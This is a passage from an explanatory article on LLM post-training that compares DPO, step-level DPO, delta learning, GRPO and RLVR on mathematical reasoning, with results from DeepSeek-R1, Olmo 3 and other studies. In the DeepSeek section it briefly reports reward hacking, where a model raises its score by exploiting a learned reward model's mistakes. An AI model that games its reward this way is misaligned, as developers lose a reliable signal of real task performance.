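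Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used a similar method to find out which of the changes matter. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without SFT, rewarding only correct final answers. On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each, training raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%.

Next, they ran the two models on the same text and compared their first choices for each next token. If the choices matched, the base model sampled the token. If they differed, the trained model's first choice went into the text, and both models continued from there. The choices differed at about 4% of positions, and this mixture scored 18.44%, which recovers 90.5% of the gain from training. The 95% confidence interval for that recovery is wide, from 77% to 109%. On MATH problems, the mixture recovered between 86.5% and 106.6% of the gain for three pairs of models,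 including one from the Llama family.

Because the responses were long, the 4 per cent of tokens that were borrowed came to about 250 per response. Each borrowed token also affected what the base model wrote next. The mixture's responses averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,248 and close to the trained model's 6,504.

### "Alright" and "Wait"

The trained model typically opened with "Alright, I have this problem". All 1,920 of the mixture's responses also began with "Alright", so Zhang and colleagues tested the word alone by forcing the base model to begin with it.

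| How the response was written | Pass@1 on 120 AIME problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% |
| The same, using the base model's own first choice wherever the two models disagree | 14.74% |
| Mixture, using the trained model's first choice wherever they disagree | 18.44% |
| Trained model | 19.32% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.48% |

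Forcing the model to begin with one word that had no mathematical content recovered 35% of the gain. The exact size of this effect is uncertain, because forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.61%, and the base model's score varied from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs. Still, the result shows that openings matter for reasoning as well as for refusals.

After the same opening, the trained model's later choices added another 5.2 percentage points, more than half of the total gain. The third row of the table shows what happened when Zhang and colleagues used the base model's most likely token, instead of a random sample from its predictions, at the positions where the models disagreed. This added only 1.5 points to the effect of "Alright", so most of the later benefit came from the particular tokens that the trained model chose. A sampling method that favours responses that are already likely under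 the base model didn't consistently help on AIME either.

The trained model also wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model, but the habit of pausing was not enough by itself to improve accuracy. Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" each time the base model began a new section straight after a formula, and accuracy fell to 4.48%. Another rule forced "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, and all 282 responses with six or more of these insertions were wrong. Slightly raising the probability of "Re", which begins words such as "Re-examining", made little difference.

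On one AIME problem, inserting "Wait" led the mixture to correct a wrong answer. The task is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$, which gives one family of 67 pairs and another of 51. In one response the mixture added them up to 118. At that point, the base model's most likely next token would have started a new section, but the trained model's was "Wait". The mixture then checked whether the two families overlapped, found that both contain $(0, 0)$, and corrected the total to 117. The base model wrote most of this check. On its own, it had failed all 16 attempts at this problem, while the mixture solved it in 10 of 16.

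However, the mixture doesn't always correct an error after writing "Wait". In one geometry problem, it placed the diagonals of a rhombus on the coordinate axes, then wrote "Wait" and a question about whether they had to lie there. They didn't, but the response kept the assumption and gave 959 instead of 480.

These visible pauses were also a small part of what changed. Zhang and colleagues sorted 9,099 replacements from successful responses to problems the base model had never solved. Openings, pauses and the prefix "Re" made up 2.6%, and ordinary wording changes made up 74.7%. The researchers didn't test the wording changes one at a time, so many may have done nothing useful. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% and the trained model 61.4%. This result bears on the separate debate over whether reinforcement learning adds new ability.

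### Where the changes fall

Chat training and RLVR both leave most tokens unchanged and act mainly where the base model is unsure. *Nudging* (2024) found that base models and their chat versions disagree more often when the base model is less certain of its next token. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern for RLVR in mathematics. They took the 10% of token positions where RLVR had changed the predictions most and tried to identify them using only the base model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the base model's uncertainty scored about 0.95, while a token's place in the response scored only 0.55 to 0.57.

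In Qi and colleagues' safety measurements, by contrast, position matters a lot. The mathematical changes are also more frequent near the start. In Zhang and colleagues' mixture, the trained model supplied 6.0% of the tokens in the first tenth of a response and between 3.1% and 3.8% in each tenth of the second half. But a quarter of the replacements came after the 70% mark, well past the point where a refusal is normally decided.

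Changes in style also appear later in a response. Lin and colleagues' list of changed tokens includes the numbers that begin list items and the "Remember" that introduces a closing reminder. These words can be used in almost the same way on any subject, whereas checking for an overlap between two families of solutions makes sense only in a problem that has two families. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' ranking measure to models trained on reasoning tasks and found a similar contrast. GRPO changed far fewer tokens than SFT, and its changes had more to do with calculation, tracking constraints and making decisions. Much of SFT's effect was on what to say and how to present it.

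The comparison between preference training and RLVR remains indirect. The safety and style measurements come from older chat models trained with both SFT and RLHF, while the math measurements come from newer base models on competition problems. None of these studies trained one copy of a model on preferences and another on checked answers, then swapped tokens between them on the same problems.

Preference training can change more than the opening of a response because its reward covers the whole response, as a final-answer check does. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that training changes a response as far in as the grader examines it. A rater who can't tell a correct solution from a flawed one therefore provides little consistent training towards correct decisions later in the response.

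## Why does direct preference optimization often fail on reasoning?

Poor judges produce poor training pairs, but DPO can also fail when the labels are accurate. In several experiments from 2024 and 2025, researchers sorted pairs of solutions by checking their final answers, so the labels didn't depend on anyone's opinion. The models they trained on these pairs with DPO became worse at mathematics. A fourth explanation for the gap is therefore the DPO algorithm itself and the way researchers build its training pairs.

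### How the loss can fall while the right answer becomes less likely

For each pair, the DPO loss depends only on the difference between $g(y_w)$ and $g(y_l)$, where $g$ is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began. Both start at zero, so the loss starts at ln 2, or 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and that of the rejected answer by 5. The loss becomes

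$$-\log \sigma\big(0.1 \times [(-2) - (-5)]\big) = -\log \sigma(0.3) \approx 0.554$$

The loss has improved, although the chosen answer is now only $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%, as likely as before. The loss would also be 0.554 if the chosen answer's log-probability had risen by 2 and the rejected answer's had fallen by 1, but the chosen answer would then be 7.4 times as likely as before.

Likelihood displacement is a fall in the probability of the chosen answer during training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report DPO pushing the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answer towards zero. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so whatever these two lose must go to others. *DPO-Shift* (2025) points out that the model then favours answers that are neither chosen nor rejected. DPO trains on a fixed set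 of pairs, so its loss doesn't score those other answers. In PPO training, the model would soon write some of them, and the reward model would score them.

This rarely matters for the email request, because if "I can't help with that" becomes less likely, much of its probability probably goes to other refusals, such as "I'm not able to do that". But the cookie problem has only one right answer, so probability that leaves a correct solution can easily end up on a wrong one.

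### Solutions that share most of their text

A right and a wrong solution to the same problem often have a lot of text in common. Suppose two solutions to the cookie problem both begin with 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, but one continues with 8 × 12 = 96 and the other with 8 × 12 = 86. A solution's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If $c$ is the shared opening, and $w$ and $l$ are the right and wrong continuations, then

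$$g(c, w) - g(c, l) = \big[g(c) + g(w \mid c)\big] - \big[g(c) + g(l \mid c)\big] = g(w \mid c) - g(l \mid c)$$

The shared opening cancels out of the loss, so this pair does nothing to preserve the correct first step. If training on other pairs makes that step less likely, the loss on this pair doesn't change.

The two solutions also use similar wording after the error, since both go on to divide by 16. DPO raises the probability of that wording in one solution and lowers it in the other, and the two updates can interfere because they change the same network. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one training step on a single pair also raised the likelihood of other answers with a similar meaning to the preferred one. The paper suggests that such spillover could cause displacement.

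According to *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), pairs of answers that differ by only a few edits can cause displacement in controlled settings, but the number of edits is a poor predictor in general. The similarity between the network's internal representations of the two answers is a better predictor.

### Three algorithms on the same pairs

In *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with two alternatives. They collected 220,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and logic, using known answers to judge correctness. They added 340,000 general pairs from UltraFeedback and used each algorithm to train Eurus-7B-SFT, their SFT model built on Mistral 7B.

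The alternatives were KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) and NCA (noise contrastive alignment). The loss in both depends on how each answer's own probability has changed, not only on the gap between two answers.

| Test | After SFT | DPO | KTO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 tests | 46.5 | 44.5 | 48.8 | 48.1 |
| MATH | 32.6 | 28.3 | 33.2 | 34.2 |
| LeetCode (programming) | 20.0 | 8.3 | 18.9 | 14.4 |
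| Mathematics over several turns | 28.4 | 32.4 | 43.6 | 38.7 |

DPO lowered eight of the 12 scores and raised four. The LeetCode score fell with all three algorithms, so DPO's loss function can't be the whole reason for that drop. A DPO run on a 70-billion-parameter model failed completely because the rewards of its answers fell without limit.

Here an answer's reward is $\beta g$, so a negative reward means the answer has become less likely. In the 7B model, the average reward of the correct solutions fell below zero with DPO but kept rising with KTO and NCA. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this matters more for reasoning than for chat. A chat message can have many good replies, so ranking them against one another may be enough, whereas a mathematics problem has far fewer right answers than wrong ones.

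Their evidence for this is that KTO ended with the highest reward for correct solutions, followed by NCA and then DPO, and the average scores follow the same order. Two rankings of three algorithms would agree by chance one time in six, and the algorithms also differ in other ways.

The researchers also applied the idea to a reward model by adding a term to its loss that separately raises the score of each correct solution and lowers the score of each wrong one. Accuracy on the reasoning part of the original RewardBench was 87.0% with this term and 77.5% without it, while accuracy on ordinary chat was about 96% either way.

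### Keeping the correct solution likely

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, tried a more direct repair in the same month. They had Llama 2 70B Chat write 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, then paired solutions whose final answer was right with ones whose answer was wrong. They trained the model on these pairs with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

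where $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the correct solution and $\alpha$, which they set to 1, controls the weight of the added term. That term is the SFT loss on the correct solution, averaged over its tokens. It increases whenever the solution becomes less likely, so the model can no longer lower both probabilities at no cost.

The added term matters most later in training. At the start, with β at 0.1, DPO pulls the correct solution's log-probability upwards with a strength of 0.05, while the added term contributes only 1/200, or 0.005, for a 200-token solution. DPO's pull weakens as the gap in $g$ between the two solutions widens, falling to 0.0047 when the gap reaches 30, while the added term's pull stays at 0.005.

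They used the same method on MATH and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the chat model's | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| SFT on correct solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT on correct solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 10.5 | 83.5 |
| DPO with the added term | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |
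| The same, after three or four rounds | 81.6 | 20.8 | 86.7 |

On MATH, plain DPO left the score almost unchanged, and DPO after SFT cut it from 16.8 to 10.5. With the added term, DPO raised the score. On GSM8K, plain DPO helped less than SFT alone, and the added term improved the result by another 11 points. Plain DPO already worked well on ARC-Challenge.

Pang and colleagues also tracked the probability of the correct solutions during training on GSM8K. It fell with plain DPO and rose with the added term, as the explanation predicts. Plain DPO still raised accuracy by six points, so displacement doesn't always make a model worse, perhaps because the model produces other correct solutions instead.

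SFT on the correct solutions wasn't enough either, because it raised the probability of the wrong solutions almost as much as that of the correct ones, even though the model never trained on them. The combined loss raises the probability of the correct solutions while lowering that of the wrong ones.

Each later round used new solutions from the latest model. Two rounds raised GSM8K accuracy to 78.0%, while one round with twice as many pairs reached only 74.8%, so fresh solutions helped more than additional solutions from the original model. Pang and colleagues don't know whether the added term is necessary when other models write the solutions, as they do in many preference datasets.

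### Pairs of single steps

Another fix, Step-DPO, changes the pairs used for training. If a wrong solution makes its first mistake in step 14 and the correct solution is worded differently, ordinary DPO lowers the probability of the 13 correct steps along with the mistake. Step-DPO instead starts from a correct partial solution and compares only two possible next steps. For the cookie problem, it would start from "4 × 2 = 8 dozen" and train the model to prefer "8 × 12 = 96" to "8 × 12 = 86". The loss is the same as in ordinary DPO, but a person or a strong model has to find the first mistake in each wrong solution.

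Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, compared this method with plain DPO and with their own method, Full-Step-DPO, which trains on complete solutions but weights each step using scores from a process reward model. It gives more weight to steps that are probably right in the correct solution and to steps that are probably wrong in the incorrect one. The table shows by how many points each method raised or lowered an SFT model's score.

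| Model and benchmark | After SFT | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.2 | −3.4 | +0.7 | +2.3 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.7 | −7.0 | +1.9 | +3.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT, MATH | 32.6 | −9.2 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT, GSM8K | 78.5 | −16.2 | +1.6 | +3.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT, MATH | 51.7 | 0.0 | +1.2 | +1.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT, GSM8K | 86.4 | +0.9 | +0.2 | +1.5 |
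| Qwen2-7B-SFT, MATH | 53.9 | −33.9 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT, GSM8K | 88.3 | −61.0 | +0.1 | +1.0 |

Plain DPO's best result was a 0.9-point gain for the DeepSeekMath model on GSM8K. Its worst was a 61-point loss on the same benchmark, where the Qwen2 model fell from 88.3% to 27.3%. A drop that large looks more like a failed training run than a normal effect of DPO, and other settings might have prevented it. Researchers who propose a replacement for DPO also have less reason to tune DPO itself. Still, three of the four models scored lower on both benchmarks after DPO.

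Step-DPO avoided these collapses but added little. Its results ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 1.9, and on two harder test sets it lowered five of eight scores. Full-Step-DPO raised every score in the table and seven of the eight on the harder test sets.

Step scores may not explain all of Full-Step-DPO's advantage over plain DPO. With Xu and colleagues' settings, no step can have more than about 1.65 times the weight of another in the same solution. The weights in each solution also sum to one, so long solutions no longer have more influence than short ones. This change alone could account for part of the improvement. The step scores probably help somewhat, since accuracy fell when the researchers made the weights much more or much less sensitive to them.

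### Strong answers against weak ones

The strongest evidence against blaming DPO is that Olmo 3's developers improved the model's reasoning with it. In the Think model's preference pairs that were made without a judge, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. To test whether the contrast between the answers mattered, Ettinger and colleagues also trained a 7B development model to imitate only the 32B model's answers.

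| Model | Average of 10 tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| 7B development model after SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| The same, after more SFT on the 32B answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| The same, after DPO on both sets of answers | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Training the 7B model to imitate the stronger model's answers lowered all ten scores. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that these answers were worse than the ones the 7B model had already learned from. When they paired the same answers with much weaker ones, DPO raised seven of the ten scores, including AIME 2025 by 7.5 points, but instruction following fell, the reverse of the usual pattern.

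DPO's loss may have caused less trouble here because a 32B and a 0.6B model write very different solutions, so the two solutions in each pair share less text. This is a guess, since the developers didn't measure it. They also chose the amount of training carefully. In tests for the Instruct model, AlpacaEval and logic-puzzle scores stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while AIME scores kept rising for longer. Training past the best point for a task made its results worse.

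The Instruct experiments also compare judged pairs with pairs labelled by model size. All of these runs started from the same 7B SFT model:

| Preference data | Average of 9 tests | MATH | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 65.5 | 23.8 |
| Answers from mostly strong models, ranked by a GPT judge | 55.4 | 72.2 | 47.5 |
| The same, with weak models added and the worst answer rejected | 57.4 | 72.6 | 47.0 |
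| Qwen3 32B preferred to Qwen3 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 | 79.1 | 46.1 |
| Judged and unjudged pairs together | 60.4 | 80.0 | 49.8 |

The best judged pairs and the unjudged pairs raised AlpacaEval scores by almost the same amount, 23.2 and 22.3 points. But the judged pairs raised MATH scores by 7.1 points, compared with 13.6 for the unjudged pairs. Both runs used DPO, so the algorithm can't explain the gap on MATH. The judge may have missed differences in reasoning, but the comparison doesn't prove this because different models wrote the two sets of answers.

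### What a model learns from the contrast

If nobody checks the answers, it isn't obvious what a model learns from preferring one to another. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Decomposing the Delta* with Nemotron-8B, a model that already reasoned well. They used DPO to train it to prefer a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to a 3-billion-parameter model's. This worked about as well as sorting answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, into right and wrong and training on those. As in the Olmo 3 experiment, training the model to imitate the preferred answers made it worse.

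They then tested whether the correctness of the answers in each pair matters. They built four kinds of pairs from one 4-billion-parameter model's solutions: right preferred to wrong, right to right, wrong to wrong, and wrong to right. All four raised the average mathematics score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. The usual choice, right preferred to wrong, did best, but beat the worst by only 1.1 points.

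Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the training signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. In another experiment, a language model rated 16,500 pairs from a 32-billion-parameter and a 3-billion-parameter model on five aspects of reasoning. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest difference in quality gave about the same mathematics results as training on all 16,500. Of the five aspects, the most useful for selecting pairs was whether each step followed from the one before.

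This fits the earlier finding that solutions with wrong answers can still be useful for SFT. But if preferring wrong solutions to right ones also raises the score, some of the gain in the four-way test may have a simpler cause that all four runs shared, such as more practice with the format. The improvements were also only one or two points on a model that was already strong.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that pairing a large model's answers with a small model's often fails. They trained OLMo2-1B-SFT, a one-billion-parameter model, on the prompts of an existing preference dataset. The original answer pairs, written by many models and judged by a language model, raised the average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points and GSM8K by 6.29. When one large and one small model wrote all the answers, the average fell by 0.14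 points and GSM8K rose by only 0.50. The latter two figures are means over several large-small pairings, including the Qwen3 32B and 0.6B models that Olmo 3 used.

They blame the two models' writing habits. If the large model has a feature such as headings in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the small model has it in a share $p_r$, a classifier that looks only at this feature picks the preferred answer with accuracy

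$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

When a large model writes the preferred answers and a small model writes the rejected ones, DPO can lower its loss by teaching the model to write headings instead of to reason better. If 90% of the large model's answers and 30% of the small model's have headings, choosing the answer with headings, and guessing when both or neither have them, identifies the preferred answer 80% of the time. More pairs from the same two models don't change this. In answers to GSM8K problems from one pair of models, a classifier that saw only formatting perfectly separated the preferred answers from the rejected ones. Models trained on pairs from only two models also became much better at telling those pairs apart, without a matching improvement on the benchmarks.

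Curci and colleagues got somewhat better results with more varied pairs. When the answers came from nine models instead of two, with no judge, three of the four models they tested improved more on average, but still much less than with judged data.

It is unclear why the same kind of pair worked so well for Olmo 3. Curci and colleagues used answers without a long chain of reasoning, but so did the Olmo 3 Instruct experiments, where unjudged pairs raised the MATH score from 65.5 to 79.1. The models Curci and colleagues trained were often much weaker, and one of them, OLMo2-1B-SFT, solved only 14.6% of the MATH problems in their test. A stronger model may be able to learn from differences in reasoning that a weaker one can't, but nobody has tested this with the same prompts and training settings.

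### Can preference training teach reasoning?

The Olmo 3 results disprove the broad claim that training on preference pairs can't improve multi-step reasoning. They provide much less evidence about people's judgements, because nobody compared the answers in the most successful pairs.

DPO's loss can't be the main reason preference training usually improves style more than reasoning. In Ivison and colleagues' tests, PPO, which doesn't use this loss, beat DPO by only 1.3 points on reasoning when trained on the same preference data. The loss does explain why some DPO runs failed even with correctly labelled solutions, and why those failures were worse in mathematics than in chat.

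## What happens when the reward checks the answer?

Changing the source of the reward can do much more to close the gap between style and reasoning than changing the algorithm, which has little effect. RLVR, which replaces preference judgements with an automatic check of the answer, has greatly improved models' scores in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it gives models new abilities or only makes them more reliable at finding solutions they could already produce.

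### One round of GRPO

Most of the studies below use GRPO. For the cookie problem, one round goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of solutions, say eight. It samples its words at random, so the solutions differ.
2. A program finds the final number in each solution and gives a reward of 1 if it is 6 and 0 if it isn't.
3. The algorithm averages the rewards. If two of the eight solutions are correct, the mean is 0.25.
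4. It subtracts the mean from each reward, which leaves an advantage of +0.75 for each correct solution and −0.25 for each wrong one.
5. It updates the model so that the tokens of the two correct solutions become more likely and those of the six wrong ones less likely.

The full formula also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

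where $r_i$ is the reward of solution $i$ and $G$ is the number of solutions in the group. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantages become about +1.73 and −0.58. This division gives rare successes more weight. A single correct solution among eight gets an advantage of 2.65, while each of four correct solutions gets 1. As in PPO, a clip function limits how far one update can move the model, and developers can add a KL penalty.

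If all eight solutions are wrong, the mean is 0, every advantage is 0, and the reward teaches the model nothing. The same happens if all eight are correct. For a model that solves a problem with probability $q$, the chance that a group contains both correct and wrong solutions is

$$1 - q^G - (1-q)^G$$

With eight solutions, the chance of getting both correct and incorrect ones is 99.2% for a problem the model solves half the time, 14.9% for one it solves 2% of the time, and 0.8% for one it solves once in 1,000 attempts. Problems far beyond the model's current ability therefore contribute almost nothing to training.

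In the same algorithm, a preference-trained reward model would give almost any two solutions different scores. A group of eight wrong solutions would therefore still produce an update, and the model being trained would learn to write more like the highest-scoring wrong solution. These score differences are useful for the email request, where one refusal can be more polite than another. For the cookie problem, they would teach presentation when the model has no correct solution to learn from.

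### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much a model can gain from checked answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. The first, R1-Zero, skipped SFT and went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It earned one reward for a correct answer, or for a program that passed its tests, and another for putting its reasoning and answer between the required tags. Training ran for 10,400 steps, and at each step the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 problems.

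R1-Zero's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised its accuracy to 86.7%. Its responses also grew much longer, and it revisited earlier steps or tried another approach more often, although the developers didn't directly reward either behavior.

The base model may already have learned a good deal about reasoning in pretraining. Guo and colleagues say the data included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. They think this let the base model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones.

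The reward largely did not measure style, and R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The model scored only 24.7 on AlpacaEval and 46.6 on IFEval. When the developers later added a reward for staying in one language, the text became easier to read but performance fell slightly.

The second model, R1, went through four stages of training after pretraining. The table gives its scores after each stage. ArenaHard is another chat benchmark that uses a language model as the judge.

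| Stage | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a few thousand readable solutions | 59.0 | 57.5 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 74.0 | 63.5 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 64.6 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with checks and preference rewards | 79.8 | 65.9 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

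The first reinforcement learning stage added 15 points on AIME and 5.7 on AlpacaEval but lowered ArenaHard by 3.8. The final stage added 1.7 points on AIME, 25.5 on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on ArenaHard. Both stages used GRPO, so the algorithm can't explain the difference between them. The results fit the view that what improves depends on the reward.

The comparison has some weaknesses. AIME scores were already high before the final stage, which left less room for improvement. The preference reward also had little chance to improve reasoning, because the reward model for helpfulness scored only the summary shown to the user. The developers excluded the reasoning to avoid interfering with it. DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, made the 66,000 judgements used to train this reward model. A separate reward model for safety scored the whole response, but the developers trained it on answers labelled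 safe or unsafe rather than on pairs of answers.

### Why DeepSeek limited learned rewards

Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models to score whole answers or single steps in reasoning problems. Their main reason was reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting the scorer's mistakes. They had found this happens with learned reward models in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model would also have taken more computing power and complicated training.

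The developers had no automatic check for chat, so they used preference rewards there, but only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. They report that more steps with these rewards may lead to reward hacking. R1-Zero, by comparison, trained on checked answers for 10,400 steps.

A reliable check can therefore make each reward more accurate and let developers keep training for longer. It also reduces the need for the KL penalty that keeps a model in RLHF close to its frozen copy, because a program that compares two numbers works equally well on answers of any kind. DeepSeek used a weak penalty and replaced the copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move much further from where it began.

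This advantage is limited to tasks whose answers can be checked reliably. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data because it is hard to tell whether they are correct, and Guo and colleagues name writing as another task without a dependable reward.

### How much of today's reasoning comes from RLVR?

AI systems have since gone far beyond school competitions, and by late 2026 they were proving conjectures that had long been open. These results show how well AI can now reason, but not which part of a model's training made them possible.

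Open models are more informative about this because their developers publish the full training process. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 78.1% on AIME 2025, while the previous generation's OLMo 2 32B Instruct scored 0.9%. RLVR was only one of many changes between the two models. Ettinger and colleagues also added examples of written-out reasoning to a late phase of pretraining, and used SFT and DPO before reinforcement learning. They report gains at every stage, and they trained the 3.1 version to show that a longer reinforcement learning run helps further. In the smaller Think 7B, however, reinforcement learning added only about two points on AIME 2025.

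RLVR can also improve a model's reasoning indirectly, when developers apply it to another model that the first one learns from. Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, used RLVR to improve a 14-billion-parameter model and then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to match its predictions. The smaller model's gain grew with the larger one's and levelled off when the larger one stopped improving.

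Benchmark scores can make RLVR look more effective than it is. Ettinger and colleagues warn that if test problems have leaked into a model's earlier training data, even rewards unrelated to correctness can raise its score as much as real ones. To avoid this, they removed problems that also appeared in the earlier training data before running RLVR directly on the Olmo 3 base model.

### Evidence that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely

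If RLVR only makes a model more reliable, the base model should be able to solve the same problems given enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen and Llama models, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RLVR models did better with only a few attempts, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RLVR version.

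In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and kept another 821 for testing:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

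On the training problems, pass@1 more than quadrupled while pass@256 fell by about three points. The model became much better at problems it could already solve sometimes, but it no longer solved a few that it had solved only rarely.

Part of this narrowing may come from overfitting. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 on the test problems, so the model was mostly learning the specific training problems. Most of the drop in pass@256 on the test problems also came in this period. The drop might have been smaller with a larger or more varied set of training problems.

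The narrowing was also much less clear in shorter training runs, which Yue and colleagues used to compare six reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO and GRPO. On the test problems, pass@256 ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. On a set of 500 MATH problems, all six ended slightly above the base model. Pass@1 on the test problems differed by only about four points between the best and worst algorithms, another sign that the choice of algorithm matters less than the reward.

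Results on individual problems support their view more strongly. Within the attempts allowed, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. Its RLVR version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the RLVR version of another model solved 20, and the original also solved 19 of those.

Zhang and colleagues' token-swapping experiment also suggests that RLVR can narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Their mixture of the two models solved more AIME problems within 256 attempts than the trained model did.

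### Checking for lucky answers

With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach the right number by luck. To see how often this happened, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems, which each model got right in less than 5% of its attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, they found sound solutions to five of six hard problems for the base model and four of six for the RLVR model. They left out one ambiguous case.

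Such checks are difficult even for researchers. They print two base-model solutions as correct, but one of these, for an AIME problem about the possessions of 900 townspeople, uses the right method and makes two arithmetic errors. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then treats 437 plus 468 as 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when the solution subtracts one from the other, and it reaches the correct answer, 73.

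### Looking inside the model

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (September 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO and tracked changes inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features that people can often interpret, and followed the same features through 13 saved versions of the model. Most of the change was in about ten features. The ones that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, breaks between steps and the marks around formulas, while the ones that grew weaker responded to the objects and units in the problem and to connecting text.

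Their reward required a correct answer inside a particular wrapper, such as a pair of tags. To separate the two requirements, they scored every answer with and without the wrapper rule:

| Model | Correct and in the wrapper | Correct in any format | Used the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
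| Before, with the features strengthened artificially | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

In this short run, the model mainly learned to put its answers in the format the grader required. The strict score more than tripled, but the share of correct answers in any format rose by only 3.3 points, well within the margin of error. Strengthening the features by hand had about the same effect as the training.

The researchers next looked at 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29.

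This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Du and colleagues picked grade-school problems on which the model's most likely answer was wrong, but its pass@1 on them was already 23.5%, and it solved 78% of them within eight attempts. Results on these problems can't show whether reinforcement learning helps with problems beyond the model's ability.

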